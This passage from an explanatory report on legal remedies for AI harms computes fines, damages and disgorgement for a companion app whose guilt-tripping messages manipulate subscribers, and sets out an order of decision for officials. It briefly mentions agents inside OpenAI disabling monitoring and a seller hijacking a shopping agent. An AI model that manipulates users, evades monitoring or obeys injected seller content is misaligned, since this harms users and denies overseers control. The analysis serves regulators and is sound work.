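| Paid shopping agent | A seller that hijacks the agent: blocked page | Provider or shop: disclosure, refunds | Manufacturer, perhaps provider, if the heater injures someone: damages | Provider, if a statute applies: surrendered commissions | Sellers who refuse to pay |

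### What the companion app would pay

The size of each remedy depends on what it is calculated from. Suppose the companion app has 5 million subscribers who each pay $120 a year, so its turnover is $600 million. About 200,000 subscribers live in Florida, and many live in the EU. The guilt-tripping message runs for one year and raises the renewal rate by one percentage point. Each extra subscriber costs $20 to serve. The message also makes 20 in every 100,000 subscribers ill, with average losses of $150,000, and 50 of them sue and win.

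- **Penalties.** If Florida proved one wilful violation per subscriber, the maximum would be 200,000 × $10,000 = $2 billion. No judge is likely to order more than three times a company's turnover. At $50 per subscriber, the penalty would be $10 million.
- **A share of turnover.** The highest fine under the EU's ban on manipulative AI would be 0.07 × $600 million = $42 million, provided the illnesses in Europe amounted to significant harm.
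- **Damages.** The 50 successful claimants would receive 50 × $150,000 = $7.5 million.
- **Surrendered profit.** The message brought in 0.01 × 5 million = 50,000 extra subscribers. At $100 profit each, the company would give up $5 million.

If all four framings applied in full, the company would pay $64.5 million, of which only $7.5 million would certainly go to people who fell ill. At the assumed rate, the message made 1,000 people ill and cost them $150 million, so 95 per cent of that harm would go uncompensated.

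The amounts also deter differently. If the company gains *G* from the message and expects to pay *S* with probability *q*, the message loses money only when

*q* > *G*/*S*.

If the company gains $5 million from the message, a $42 million fine deters it if it expects a more than 12 per cent chance of paying. For a $10 million penalty, that chance must be above 50 per cent. Having to surrender the profit alone never makes the company expect a loss, because even if it were certain to pay, it would break even. The calculation also assumes that one court can take the whole profit. A Florida court that could take only the profit from Floridians, who are 4 per cent of subscribers, would recover $200,000.

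### An order of decision

An official with a new case can take the questions in this order, which puts urgent steps first and expensive proof later.

1. Is anyone in danger now? If so, ask the provider to intervene or a judge to order it, and tell every company involved to keep its records.
2. Who can stop the behaviour? Repeat the conversation and change one thing at a time. Send the case to a security team if the cause is an outsider, and otherwise investigate the provider or deployer.
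3. Did a business make a false claim or hide a payment? If it did, a consumer agency can begin with documents and may not need an experiment.
4. Does anyone have a diagnosed injury? That person should get advice about suing, because a state's penalties may not pay for treatment.
5. If nobody lied or fell ill, did a business exploit people's trust or weaknesses? An agency can allege unfairness, and a court can apply a duty of loyalty where one exists.
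6. Did the harm fall on people who never dealt with the business? A safety regulator may be able to act, and public nuisance is a possibility if the harm is to a right everyone shares.

Officials should not stop at the first "yes". The surveyor's case, for example, could produce one at steps 1, 3 and 4.

### How the routes help and hinder one another

Evidence gathered for one route often helps another. A state can demand a company's internal tests before it sues, and a family can use whatever becomes public. Florida's motion for an injunction draws on security incidents, including the Hugging Face breach and attempted hacks of US government websites. These incidents are relevant to whether OpenAI's safety claims were true, but they provide almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT manipulates lonely teenagers, and a judge could reasonably ask Florida to keep the two subjects separate.

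Remedies can also conflict. If a consumer agency made the company behind the companion app delete its model, the woman with depression might lose the best evidence of how it behaved, so the order should require the company to keep a sealed copy for the courts. Fines can also use up money that injured users need, so an agency could reduce its penalty if the company compensated those users first.

The hardest conflict is between secrecy and disclosure. Security teams keep their methods secret because an operator who learns how a provider spotted its accounts will change its habits. Consumer agencies and courts usually want facts made public. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state now alleges that OpenAI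 replied with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. Some redactions may protect real security details, but disclosing the number of incidents would not help an attacker much.

Disclosure can also hurt the company that makes it. Boone reports that California cites OpenAI's own October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers may now want the company to publish less. Legislators could counter this by reducing penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and increasing them for incidents it hides.

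A provider that found the election bots could also split the information. It would publish the number of accounts, the dates, the subjects and roughly how many voters had replied, so voters would learn that some of the neighbours they had argued with were bots. It would give the detection methods to a regulator in confidence. If the FTC later sued the contractor, a judge could let both sides' experts examine those methods under a protective order.
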